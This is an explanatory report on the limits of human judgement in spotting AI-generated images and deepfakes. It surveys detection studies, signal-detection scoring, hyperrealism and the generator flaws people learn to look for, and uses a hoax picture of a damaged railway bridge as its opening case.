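# The limits of human judgement in deepfake detection and the safeguards that support it

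## Where people are asked to judge whether an image is real

Deepfake detection means distinguishing genuine recordings from images, video and sound that AI has made or altered. People do much of it by eye. They can also use detectors, programs that estimate from an image's content whether AI made it, and marks or signed records that some cameras and image generators attach to their files. All of these methods sometimes fail, and a person often makes the final decision about whether to believe a picture, publish it, take it down or act on it. Psychologists and computer scientists have measured how well people do, usually by showing volunteers a mixture of real and AI-made images and counting their mistakes.

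On the night of 3 December 2025, Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, had to decide whether a picture of a damaged bridge was real. A magnitude 3.3 earthquake had shaken Lancashire and the southern Lake District, in north-west England. It did no reported damage, but soon afterwards a social media account posted a picture that appeared to show severe damage to Carlisle Bridge, which carries the railway through Lancaster. *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates* (Abo Marq, 2025) reports that Network Rail learned of the picture at 00:30, stopped all trains over the bridge and sent engineers to inspect it. The bridge was sound, and the line fully reopened at about 02:00. The closure delayed 32 services, including freight trains, according to *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (1News, 2025).

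Two weeks later, nobody had traced the picture, and *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), by the law firm CMS, describes it only as suspected of being AI-generated. The suspicion is strong. The BBC ran the picture through a chatbot and identified signs of AI generation. Naomi Owusu, who heads a live-publishing company, listed others for the newspaper Metro: the light was too intense, the fallen stones looked oddly fresh, and a metal fence that normally stands there was missing. She added that none of these details proved anything alone. Engineers and a BBC reporter confirmed that the bridge was intact by going to see it.

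Lord Hendy, the transport minister, told Parliament that Network Rail had treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a call from a member of the public. Staff first halt or slow the trains. While an inspection team travels to the site, others check the report against drivers' accounts, CCTV and the systems that monitor the structure. Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025) reproduces the answer.

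Owusu thought that checks ought to come before action. That seems the wrong order for a railway bridge at night, because the two possible mistakes had such different consequences. Believing a fake meant a delay of an hour and a half, when most of the traffic was freight and sleeper trains with some slack in their timetables. Disbelieving a genuine picture could have sent a train onto a broken bridge, so Network Rail had enough reason to act once it thought the picture might be real.

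### What a deepfake is and how software makes one

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered by AI to pass for real. A synthetic image is one generated entirely or mostly by AI, whether or not it is meant to deceive. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) explains that the "deep" comes from deep neural networks, the layered statistical models that generate the content.

The EU AI Act's legal definition of a deepfake covers more than the faces many people associate with the word. It includes AI content that resembles "existing" people, objects, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful" (European Commission, *Article 3*). In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) counted buildings as objects, interpreted "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, and said no intent to deceive is required. An AI picture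 of a broken bridge with no one in it therefore qualifies. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, one of the Commission's own examples, does not, because no one would take it for a photograph of an event. Colour correction and the removal of a passer-by usually fall outside the definition too, but substantial AI editing of the background in a news photograph may fall within it. There is no clear line between a processed photograph and a manipulated one, so people asked to judge an image "real" or "fake" sometimes have no good answer to give.

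Most of the images in the research come from two kinds of model. One is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture. The discriminator acts as a detector, estimating which images in a mixture are real photographs and which came from the generator. Training repeatedly adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them, until the discriminator can barely tell the generator's pictures from real photographs.

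A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, software adds random noise to real photographs in steps until only static is left, and a network learns to estimate the noise in each picture. To make a new image, the model starts from static and subtracts a little of the estimated noise at a time, usually guided by a written description, until a picture remains. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) notes that Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Adobe Firefly work this way. Many of the experiments on human detection used portraits made by GANs, a different type of model, and results about close-up faces may not carry over to images of a crowd, a street or a railway bridge.

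### Who judges, and what they can consult

An ordinary viewer scrolling through a news feed has the picture, a caption, perhaps some comments, and a few seconds. Viewers can look further, but the tools within easy reach are not equally reliable. In November 2025, after a knife attack on a train near Huntingdon, in eastern England, people asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, about an AI-generated image of an injured passenger and were told that it appeared to be a genuine photo. Google Lens, a picture-search tool, returned an AI summary that attributed the same image to a BBC news report. *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews* (2025), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, documents both errors. A month later, a different chatbot helped to expose the bridge picture. Kamali and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Aslett and others in which looking up misinformation online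 could make people believe it more. For one viewer, a mistake often leads to nothing worse than a false belief or an embarrassing share, but it can empty a bank account if the image is part of a fraud.

Moderators at the large platforms have more information than viewers do, which may include the account's history, other copies of the image and a detector's score. But they see only part of the traffic, because software now makes most of the first decisions. Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, points out that Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act involves "appropriately qualified staff" only afterwards. This is one form of "human in the loop", in which a person makes or confirms a decision that a system could otherwise make alone. A moderator's error either leaves a deepfake in circulation or removes a genuine photograph, which might be a record of a crime.

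*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), argues that adding a person to an automated process does not by itself produce better decisions, since that person may lack the time, knowledge or authority to overrule the machine. The EDPS, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, defines oversight as requiring someone who actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene.

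Journalists and fact-checkers can look beyond the image by telephoning a witness, looking for an earlier copy, comparing the scene with known photographs or, as in Lancaster, going there. But they have little time, and events that people care about attract fakes within days. After two police officers died in a crash on the A66 near Middlesbrough in August 2026, AI-generated portraits that claimed to show them were circulating by the following Monday, according to Full Fact's *Fake portraits of police officers killed in crash shared online* (2026). Printing such a portrait misleads readers and wrongs the families, but too much caution leads newsrooms to reject real pictures and the true stories that depend on them.

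Intelligence analysts can compare an image with other reporting, some of it secret. Their assessments, including any mistakes, go to senior officials who will probably never look at the image themselves. Courts have the most time and the most sources to consult. A judge can ask for the original file and the device that recorded it, hear experts from both sides, and have the photographer questioned under oath. A court's mistake may also be the hardest to undo, whether the court convicts someone on a fabricated image or rejects a genuine one that would have cleared them.

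### How to score a judge

All these people can make two kinds of error, and a single percentage doesn't show which. Researchers therefore start from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of synthetic images that a judge calls synthetic. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of real images that the judge wrongly calls synthetic. This differs from the usual sense of "false alarm" on a railway, where it suggests stopping a train for nothing.

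Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. When half the images are synthetic it equals (H + 1 − F) / 2, and a judge who guesses, or who answers "real" every time, scores about 50%. (With any other mixture the formula changes, which has large consequences where fakes are rare.)

To separate skill from habit, psychologists use signal detection theory. Suppose that every image leaves the viewer with some impression of fakeness, weak or strong. Impressions from real images form one bell curve and impressions from synthetic images form another, further along the scale. The viewer sets a cut-off and says "synthetic" to anything beyond it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. Response bias is a leaning towards one answer whatever the image shows, and its measure, c, gives the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint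 between the curves. Kamali and colleagues use the standard formulas:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.9) is about 1.28 and Z(0.1) is about −1.28. A d′ of zero means the viewer cannot tell the images apart. A positive c means the viewer leans towards answering "real", and a negative c means they lean towards "synthetic".

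Take two invented judges who each see 100 images, 50 of them synthetic and 50 real.

| | Trusting judge | Suspicious judge |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images called synthetic | 25 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Real images called synthetic | 5 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Hit rate | 50% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Response bias (c) | +0.64 | −0.64 |

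The judges are equally accurate and equally sensitive, but they suit different jobs. If all 100 pictures showed damaged bridges and trains stopped whenever the judge said "real", the trusting judge would stop trains for 25 fakes and let them run onto 5 broken bridges, while the suspicious judge would stop them for 5 fakes and let them run onto 25 broken bridges. The trusting judge is therefore safer for the railway. A picture editor with plenty of other photographs would prefer the suspicious judge, who accepts a fifth as many fakes.

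The scores also show why a warning to "look out for fakes" can seem to work when it teaches nothing. If a viewer only moves the cut-off and says "synthetic" more often, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both rise, but d′ does not change. This would look like an improvement in an experiment that tests people only on synthetic images.

### The claim and its rival

Human perception may be useful evidence about whether an image is real, but it may not be reliable enough to be the primary safeguard. *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,276 people, whose accuracy on still images was 49.4%, and concluded that people's perceptual abilities are "no longer a suitable defense against deceptive synthetic media". The study deliberately removed captions, comments and any chance to look things up, so participants had only their eyes and ears to go on. Its results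 therefore don't show how well the same people would do with time and the means to investigate. The paper recommends teaching people to cross-reference and check facts, alongside technical measures such as detectors and watermarks, which are signals embedded in the image for software to read.

Kamali and colleagues, whose team includes a researcher at the US National Security Agency, take the rival view that trained people remain indispensable because the tools fail too. They base this on work with 32 American intelligence analysts. Detectors lose accuracy when someone crops, compresses or resizes an image, and social media platforms do this routinely. Detectors trained to find flaws in GAN images often miss those in images from diffusion models. The team argues that no detector's result is enough on its own, and that in practice "Analysts end up making the call." Half an hour of training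 improved their analysts' judgements.

This argument is right that if the software is unreliable, somebody has to decide what to do with its output. But the need for a person to decide does not make that person's judgement of images reliable. The same analysts were right on 72% of images before the training, even though the experiment let them zoom in and take their time.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Kamali and colleagues offer training as a complement to detectors, and Cooke and colleagues want people to check facts by other means. They differ when someone has only the picture and an inconclusive detector score. On the view that favours training, the person should then rely on a trained eye. That would be safe only if training made people better at telling real images from fake ones, rather than just more suspicious, and if the improvement lasted and held for images from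 the next generator.

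## How accurately people tell synthetic images from real ones

Das found that US adults identified about 71% of images from early versions of Midjourney as AI-generated, but only 54% of images from models released since 2025. Das reported these results in 2026 in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI.

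Both numbers are hit rates, the share of synthetic images that people correctly identified as synthetic. A hit rate of 54% amounts to guessing if the same people also call about half of all real photographs synthetic. If they made that mistake with only one real photograph in five, d′ would be about 0.9, which is a modest but real ability. The drop in the hit rate is easier to interpret than the rates themselves, because if people judged the old and new images by the same standard, the newer ones look more like photographs.

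Other tests have produced anything from just under 50% to 85%, sometimes with images made in the same year.

The Microsoft AI for Good Lab built an online game in which each player judged 15 images, one at a time, as real or synthetic. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed the completed games from 1 to 8 August 2024, when 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements. The game picked images at random from 350 real photographs and about 700 synthetic images from diffusion models such as DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney v6, plus some GAN faces. Players were right 62% of the time. They recognised 63% of the synthetic images, and the published totals imply that they called about 40% of the real photographs synthetic. These two rates give a d′ of roughly 0.6.

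Roca and colleagues describe the average player's accuracy as just slightly better than flipping a coin. The comparison is imperfect because about two thirds of the images players saw were synthetic. Someone who answered "synthetic" every time would have scored 67% and beaten the average player, despite a d′ of zero.

A year later, people did far better in a test that used only portraits. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 between August 2025 and January 2026. Each participant judged ten real faces and ten synthetic ones, with no time limit. The researchers made each synthetic face by having ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3 write a prompt to recreate a real portrait, then generating a new portrait from that prompt. Mean accuracy was 85.2%, and at least half of the participants scored 90% or more.

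Kim and Kim warn that this does not show that people have improved, because they tested one set of images in one period. Their procedure also gave participants some help, since everyone began with four practice images, including one portrait from each of the two generators, and learned the right answers before the scoring started. The researchers recruited through online communities and social media, which probably attracted people already interested in the subject.

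In early September 2025, while the portrait experiment was under way, the market-research firm Conjointly showed 301 US adults six real images and six made with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* reports that they correctly identified 52% of the synthetic images and 49% of the real ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet participants in the portrait study recognised around nine in ten of the faces from Imagen 3, which is also Google's. The year of testing and the company that made the software evidently don't determine how well people do.

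### What the pooled studies show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, which should be less sensitive to the quirks of any single quiz. Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants in *As good as chance*. Their estimates for each medium, with uncertainty intervals, are as follows.

| Medium | Pooled accuracy | Interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
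| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% | 15 |
| All media | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% | 67 |

Diel and colleagues conclude that people perform at chance level with every medium, because every interval includes 50%. But the interval for images also includes the 62% from Microsoft's quiz. With only 18 results, which are inconsistent with one another, a meta-analysis can't distinguish that accuracy from guessing. The ranking of the media is also uncertain, because audio has the highest average but also the widest interval.

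The meta-analysis also reports a separate pooled odds ratio of 0.64, which it converts to a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake (0.64 divided by 1.64). If people catch 39% of fakes but are right on 55.5% of all items, they must be right on about 72% of real items, assuming half the items were real. This estimate is rough because the two pooled figures do not rest on exactly the same results, but it suggests that much of the failure to catch fakes comes from a tendency to answer "real".

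The searches for this meta-analysis ended in October 2024, so none of its images came from the generators people use now. It serves best as a baseline for the period before those generators.

Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled results on still images of faces from 36 studies, covering 51 experiments and 13,197 participants, and found an accuracy of 56.1%. This is only about three points higher than the other team's figure for images, but Stockner and colleagues conclude that people perform above chance. The two teams differ mainly on whether the evidence is precise enough to rule out guessing. People were more accurate with real faces than with synthetic ones. Results varied a great deal between studies, and part of this variation was associated with the year of publication, the quality of the study, the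 type of deepfake and the way participants gave their answers.

The survey of 1,276 people by Cooke and colleagues is at the bottom of this range, with 49.4% accuracy on still images. The team designed it to resemble scrolling through a news feed. They object that many other experiments offer help that a feed does not: unlimited time, instant feedback, a real and a fake item side by side, or advance notice of how many items are fake. Across images, audio and video together, their participants recognised 64.6% of the authentic items and 38.8% of those with synthetic content. In signal detection theory, these rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.1 and a c of about +0.3, meaning that participants could barely tell the two apart and clearly leaned towards answering "real".

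Accuracy was only slightly higher for the other media, at 50.7% for silent video, 53.7% for audio and 54.5% for video with sound. Cooke and colleagues showed 30 of the clips both with and without their soundtracks, and the sound raised accuracy from 50.7% to 55.9%. Viewers of a clip with sound can check the voice as well as the picture for flaws, so they have more to examine than in a still image.

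### Why the results differ

The best evidence on the causes comes from a large experiment that varied several of them at once. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports 749,828 judgements made by 50,444 people on a public website in 2024. The main phase used 149 real photographs and 450 images generated by Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Participants correctly identified 76% of the synthetic images and 74% of the real ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.3.

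The images were difficult. The team generated more than 3,000, kept those that did not look artificial at first glance, and then excluded from the analysis the 68 synthetic and 4 real images that more than 90% of visitors had judged correctly. The team also excluded visitors who failed an attention check by not recognising one obviously synthetic picture. However, the participants were visitors to a website called Detect Fakes, so they were already looking for fakes.

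#### The generator and the subject

How well people recognise synthetic images depends partly on the generator. In the portrait study, the same people judged faces that two generators had made from the same photographs. Phone users recognised 88% of the Imagen 3 faces as synthetic and 80% of the ChatGPT-4o faces, and computer users showed a similar gap.

Images from older generators can be harder to recognise than those from newer ones. Players of Microsoft's quiz failed to recognise 55% of the faces made by GANs, an older kind of model than the others in the quiz. This was the highest error rate for any type of generator, according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025). Roca and colleagues suggest that GAN faces look like amateur snapshots because developers trained the models on such pictures, while they often tune diffusion models towards a polished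 studio style that the public has learned to recognise. If they are right, part of what people detect is this style, and they will lose that clue whenever someone asks for a picture that looks as if it was taken on an ordinary phone.

Players also had a success rate below 50% on photographs in which Microsoft's researchers had replaced a single object or area with a synthetic one, a technique called inpainting. Most of an inpainted picture is still a real photograph, so players who judge it by their overall impression can wrongly conclude that it is real.

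Studies disagree on whether people judge images of people more accurately than images of landscapes. Players in Microsoft's game were right about 65% of images of people and 59% of landscapes, according to PetaPixel. An earlier experiment by Lu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not always believing*, also found higher accuracy on people than on landscapes. The survey by Cooke and colleagues found the reverse, with 46.6% accuracy on human faces and 54.7% on landscapes. The difference between faces and other subjects remained after the team controlled for which model had made the images.

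Both teams draw on the psychology of faces to explain their results. Roca and colleagues argue that people are so good at perceiving faces that they notice when something is off. Cooke and colleagues argue that people take in a face as a whole and therefore overlook flawed details. Each explanation is plausible on its own, but the two predict opposite results, and neither team tested its explanation. It seems safer to conclude that the difference depends on the particular faces and landscapes in each collection.

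#### Complexity, time and selection

Kamali and colleagues grouped their pictures by the complexity of the scene: a close-up of one person, one full figure, a posed group, and a group in the middle of an activity. A busy scene has more hands, objects and shadows that a generator can get wrong. The team found it hard to make pictures other than portraits without noticeable flaws, and almost everyone recognised a few of these pictures as synthetic. Many experiments use only close-up portraits, which are the easiest pictures to generate well, so they may underestimate how accurately people would judge pictures of crowds or streets.

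Kamali and colleagues found that display time also affected accuracy. After each visitor's first five images, their website randomly limited the viewing time for each further image to 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or set no limit. Because the limits were random, the effect can't simply reflect more careful people looking for longer.

Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found a similar pattern without imposing time limits. Quick answers were close to random, and correct answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones only after about 15 seconds, although the average response took 7.3 seconds. This pattern may arise because more careful people take longer to answer. People can also take longer when an image is difficult to judge. Among phone users in the portrait study, correct verdicts of "synthetic" came faster than correct verdicts of "real", as would be expected if some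 fakes were immediately obvious.

The researchers' choice of images may matter most. To get difficult cases, Pavão ran the captions of about 60 real photographs of men and women through Midjourney v7 several times each and kept the most realistic result for each caption. His 165 participants were right 54% of the time. He acknowledges the selection and defends it on the grounds that people who post synthetic pictures also choose their best attempt. That defence is fair if the worry is deliberate deception, because someone who needs one convincing picture of a broken bridge can generate fifty and discard the rest, so the quality of the average picture doesn't matter.

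Microsoft's researchers instead mixed easy and difficult images to represent a generator's average output, which is closer to what someone sees in a feed full of casual posts. Kamali and colleagues added a second phase to measure the effect of selection directly. They generated at least 11 images for each of 39 prompts and used all 482 without selecting among them. They found that human selection substantially influenced accuracy, and concluded that the models of 2024 could not yet consistently produce convincing images without a person to pick the good ones. The study does not show how much later models still depend on human selection.

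The choice of real photographs also affects the results, though it gets too little attention. In Microsoft's quiz of about a thousand images, only three were identified correctly less than 20% of the time, and all three were real. The lowest, at 12.6%, was a photograph from the US national archives of American troops in Afghanistan. The light is strange, and the rotor blades of a helicopter beside them look motionless because of the camera's fast shutter. If the quiz had included more photographs like that, people would have looked much worse at detecting AI, even with the same synthetic images.

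Another reason real photographs are difficult to judge is that hardly anything visible can prove an image is real, whereas a flaw such as an extra finger can prove it is synthetic. In the main phase of the website experiment, the highest accuracy on any single image was 99% for synthetic images and 92% for real photographs.

### Faces that look more real than real ones

With some sets of faces, people call synthetic faces real more often than they call real faces real, an effect psychologists call hyperrealism. People who could not tell the two apart would call both kinds real equally often. In hyperrealism, the false-alarm rate (synthetic faces called real) is higher than the hit rate (real faces called real), so d′ is negative. Kim and Kim cite earlier research that found the effect in certain synthetic faces, especially white ones, and other research in which viewers rated synthetic faces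 as more trustworthy than real ones.

Hyperrealism is easy to confuse with a bias toward answering "real". People with this bias also miss most fakes, but they accept even more of the real pictures. Participants in the survey by Cooke and colleagues accepted about 61% of synthetic items as real and about 65% of authentic ones, so they showed this bias but, on average, no hyperrealism. The same bias probably explains why the 39% chance of catching a deepfake in the first meta-analysis looks "worse than chance".

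In a study described in the University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (November 2026), Natalie Ebner, a psychologist at the university, and her colleagues showed 80 faces, half of them synthetic, to 126 people aged 18 to 89. The participants rated how real each face looked while a scanner recorded activity in the anterior insula, a region deep in the brain that helps to pick out important or suspicious information. Both younger and older people rated the synthetic faces as more real than the real ones, and the difference was larger in the older group. The anterior insula was less active when people looked at synthetic faces, and the weaker its response, the more real the faces seemed.

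Ebner's explanation is that generated faces resemble an average of many faces. Average faces have fewer distinctive features. People find them attractive and easy to take in, and may mistake these qualities for signs that a face is real.

The ratings are enough to establish the hyperrealism, because they record what people believed about the faces. The scans show that the insula responds differently to the two kinds of face, in line with those beliefs, but they cannot show which comes first. Low activity in the insula might make a face convincing, or it might result from the face already being convincing. To find out, researchers would have to alter activity in the insula and see whether judgements changed. The insula is also connected to many other regions, so low activity there is not a direct measure of low suspicion. The scans do not explain the effect of age, because the insula responded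 about equally in the younger and older groups, and they did not test the idea about average faces.

Worse-than-chance performance is slightly hopeful, because people who consistently rate synthetic faces as more real are responding to some difference between the two kinds, even though they misinterpret it. If they had no information, their ratings would be even. In principle, someone could learn to be suspicious of smooth, typical, agreeable faces, although they would then also suspect real people who look that way.

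Hyperrealism doesn't seem to be the general rule. An average accuracy above 50%, such as the 56.1% that Stockner and colleagues found across experiments on faces, means that people generally judge real faces to be real more often than synthetic ones. In the portrait study, phone users took about 20% of the ChatGPT-4o faces for real, compared with about 85% of the real ones. Hyperrealism occurs with some collections of faces and some generators, and a viewer can't tell whether a profile picture comes from one of them.

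### Confidence and age

Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* reports that 57% of 1,509 US adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether text, images or video came from AI. Taking a test can quickly change people's minds. In *AI or Not?*, Gallagher (2025) reports that 46% of the people in an online safety survey called synthetic images hard to spot before taking a quiz, and 91% did afterwards.

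Researchers in Australia gave an online test to 125 people, 36 of whom had exceptional skill at recognising faces, and compared their confidence with their performance on the same faces. According to ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) and a report by TechSpot, people with ordinary skills scored only slightly better than chance, and both groups overestimated themselves to the same degree.

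Confidence is still some guide to accuracy. Kim and Kim found that more confident participants tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.41 among phone users and 0.27 among computer users (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match in order). This is compatible with widespread overconfidence, because almost everyone can overrate themselves while the more confident are still somewhat better than the less confident. An editor can therefore make some use of confidence when deciding which colleague to ask, but a person's own feeling of certainty is poor evidence that they have judged a picture correctly.

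Familiarity with the subject predicts accuracy even less well. In the portrait study, phone users who often came across AI-generated content did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.25. But in the survey by Cooke and colleagues, people who called themselves highly familiar with synthetic media scored 51.9%, not meaningfully different from the 51.1% scored by those who had not known about it. Seeing many fakes may help in a way that having heard of them does not.

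Older people do worse in several of these studies, but by very different amounts. In the portrait study, accuracy among phone users fell by 0.61 percentage points per year of age, or about 24 points between ages 25 and 65. Among computer users, it fell by 0.23 points per year, or about 9 points over the same span. Among phone users in their fifties, women scored about 8 points lower than men, and among those in their sixties, 16 points lower. Computer users showed no such gap, though few of them were that old.

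A small screen may hide the details that distinguish synthetic images from real ones, but the study can't establish this because participants chose their own devices. People in their sixties who take a quiz on a computer may differ in other ways from those who take it on a phone.

Kim and Kim calculate that lower confidence statistically accounts for part of the decline in accuracy with age. However, participants rated their confidence after the 20 judgements, so those who had struggled may have felt less sure as a result. In the survey by Cooke and colleagues, age accounted for only about 4% of the variation in people's scores, and the decline was smaller for images than for audio. Age is therefore a weak predictor of how well an individual will judge a photograph.

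### How far it is true that people are "at chance"

The published rates for real and synthetic items allow only a rough comparison by d′, because the rates are averaged over many people.

| Study | Items | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Mixed subjects, 2023 or earlier | 56% | 33% | 0.6 |
| Roca and colleagues | Mixed subjects, average quality, 2024 | 63% | about 40% | 0.6 |
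| Kamali and colleagues | Mostly people, selected, 2024 | 76% | 26% | 1.3 |
| Cooke and colleagues | All media, simulated news feed | 39% | 35% | 0.1 |
| Pavão | Men and women, best attempts, 2025 | 52% | 44% | 0.2 |
| Conjointly | One new generator, 2025 | 52% | 51% | 0.0 |
| Kim and Kim, phone users | Portraits, two generators, 2025 | 84% | about 15% | 2.0 |

In three of these results, people performed roughly at chance. In two of them, people judged images from a strong recent generator, and Pavão had also selected his images by hand. In the third, they judged items in something like a news feed. A determined deceiver would work in similar conditions, so the claim that people perform at chance holds roughly where it matters most.

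People can do better than chance at telling synthetic images from real ones. Participants shown portraits from major generators of 2025 achieved a d′ of 2.0, which is a substantial ability. Even the d′ of 0.6 in Microsoft's quiz, based on 287,000 judgements, is far too consistent to be luck. People's answers also depend on the image, even in the hardest tests, so it is wrong to describe them as "a coin toss". Pavão's participants averaged 54%, but their accuracy on single images ranged from 26% to 87%. How deceptive a given picture is matters more than the average, and can't be worked out from it.

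The tests differ from ordinary life in ways that mostly inflate people's accuracy. Participants are told that some of the pictures are fake, so they examine each one for signs of fakery. Someone scrolling past a photograph of a flood is thinking about the flood rather than whether the photograph is real. Outside a quiz, people must first become suspicious without a prompt, and no study in the table shows how often they would.

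Most quizzes show at least about as many fakes as real pictures. Participants who expect this mixture have reason to answer "synthetic" about half the time, which raises the share of fakes they catch. Where fakes are rarer, people would presumably need stronger evidence before calling an image synthetic, and would miss more fakes even if they were just as able to tell the two apart.

The lack of captions and account names could make synthetic images harder or easier to identify. These details might expose a fake that looks perfect, or make it more persuasive, for example when a caption links a synthetic picture to a real earthquake.

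## What people look for, and how far training, expertise and crowds help

Before any training, the 32 intelligence analysts whom Kamali and colleagues tested looked mainly at people's bodies. When they judged a picture to be AI-generated, they could type a reason, and 58% of the 250 reasons they gave mentioned anatomy, sometimes in a single word such as "fingers". Checking hands first is sensible, but close-up portraits usually don't show them, and generators also make mistakes with objects, shadows and fabrics.

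### Five kinds of visible flaw

The expert who trained the analysts taught them to look for five kinds of artifacts, or flaws a generator leaves in an image. Anatomical artifacts are mistakes in the body, such as a sixth finger or pupils of different shapes. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, add some subtler ones: three prominent front teeth, hair that merges into the skin, and ears that cannot be separated from the hair around them.

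Stylistic artifacts affect the look of a picture more than its content. Skin may look waxy, details may be unnaturally sharp, or an ordinary scene may be lit like a film. One trained analyst noticed compression damage in a person's clothes but not in their hair, although both were in the same plane of focus.

Functional artifacts are things that could not work, such as a chair whose seat floats, a door that opens onto empty space, or a sign with garbled lettering. Physical artifacts break the rules of light and space, with inconsistent shadows, reflections or lines of perspective. The analysts cited these less often after training (7% of their reasons, down from 20%), perhaps because other flaws are easier to point to.

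Sociocultural artifacts are scenes that don't fit their time or place. Recognising them takes knowledge of the subject rather than of AI. The fence missing from the picture of Carlisle Bridge was a similar clue, useful only to someone who knew the bridge.

The strength of a cue as evidence depends on how often it also appears in real photographs. Its likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it in a synthetic image divided by the probability of seeing it in a real one. If half of all synthetic portraits had mismatched earrings and one real portrait in twenty did, the ratio would be 10. That would be strong evidence but not proof, because some people wear mismatched earrings on purpose. Real photographs can also have technical flaws that look like signs of synthesis, so the analysts' trainer included some with compression and focus faults.

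### Why a cue can vanish

Guo and colleagues searched 100 portraits from each of five generators for visible flaws. StyleGAN2 (2020), StyleGAN3 (2021) and GRAM-HD (2023) are GANs. Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) is a diffusion model, and "GPT-5" refers to the OpenAI image generator available through ChatGPT in 2025. The table gives the share of portraits with each flaw.

| Flaw | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN3 | GRAM-HD | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GPT-5 |
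|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or shape of teeth | 1–20% | 20–50% | 20–50% | none | none |
| Hair fused with skin | 20–50% | over 50% | 20–50% | 20–50% | 1–20% |
| Strange skin pattern | 1–20% | over 50% | over 50% | over 50% | none |
| Mismatched earrings (where worn) | over 50% | over 50% | over 50% | 20–50% | none |
| Too perfect, idealised style | none | none | none | over 50% | over 50% |

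Someone who had learned from StyleGAN3 to check teeth and earrings would have found nothing wrong with any of the GPT-5 portraits. The idealised style that gave most of those away was absent from all three GANs. Some flaws are peculiar to a single generator: skin in StyleGAN3 portraits often contains tiny oval or diamond-shaped patterns, which become clear only under magnification. (A different annotator labelled each generator's portraits, so some of the smaller differences may come from the annotators, although one researcher reviewed all the labels.)

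These flaws come from how developers built, trained and tuned a particular generator, and the next version may not have them. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* points out that a clue can disappear with a software update or just a different prompt.

### Training on five generators

Guo and colleagues then tested 524 people. Each participant saw real portraits mixed with synthetic ones from only one of the five generators. Participants judged ten single portraits and ten real-synthetic pairs, took a short training course, and then judged the same number of new portraits. One group took a general course, with a five-minute video and ten practice questions about flaws from all five generators. The other group watched a video of one to three minutes and answered five questions about the generator whose portraits they were judging. The table shows accuracy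 on single portraits before and after training.

| Generator | General training | Training on that generator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

Before training, people did worst on images from the oldest generator and best on those from the two newest. Guo and colleagues explain that anyone can notice an overly polished picture, but people need to learn where to look for the small, local flaws in StyleGAN portraits.

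The choice of real photographs probably contributed as well. They all came from a collection of portraits on the photo-sharing site Flickr. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) note that StyleGAN3's developers trained it on the same collection. StyleGAN3 therefore imitates the kind of real photograph that participants were shown, while a glossy portrait from a newer generator stands out. The order might have been different if the real photographs had been studio portraits, or if the researchers had asked the newer generators for casual snapshots.

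The results don't show that newer generators are generally easier to recognise. The images were all high-resolution portraits, with only 30 synthetic ones per generator, and the GPT-5 images came from a 2025 system. In Das's survey, people recognised only 54% of images from models released since 2025.

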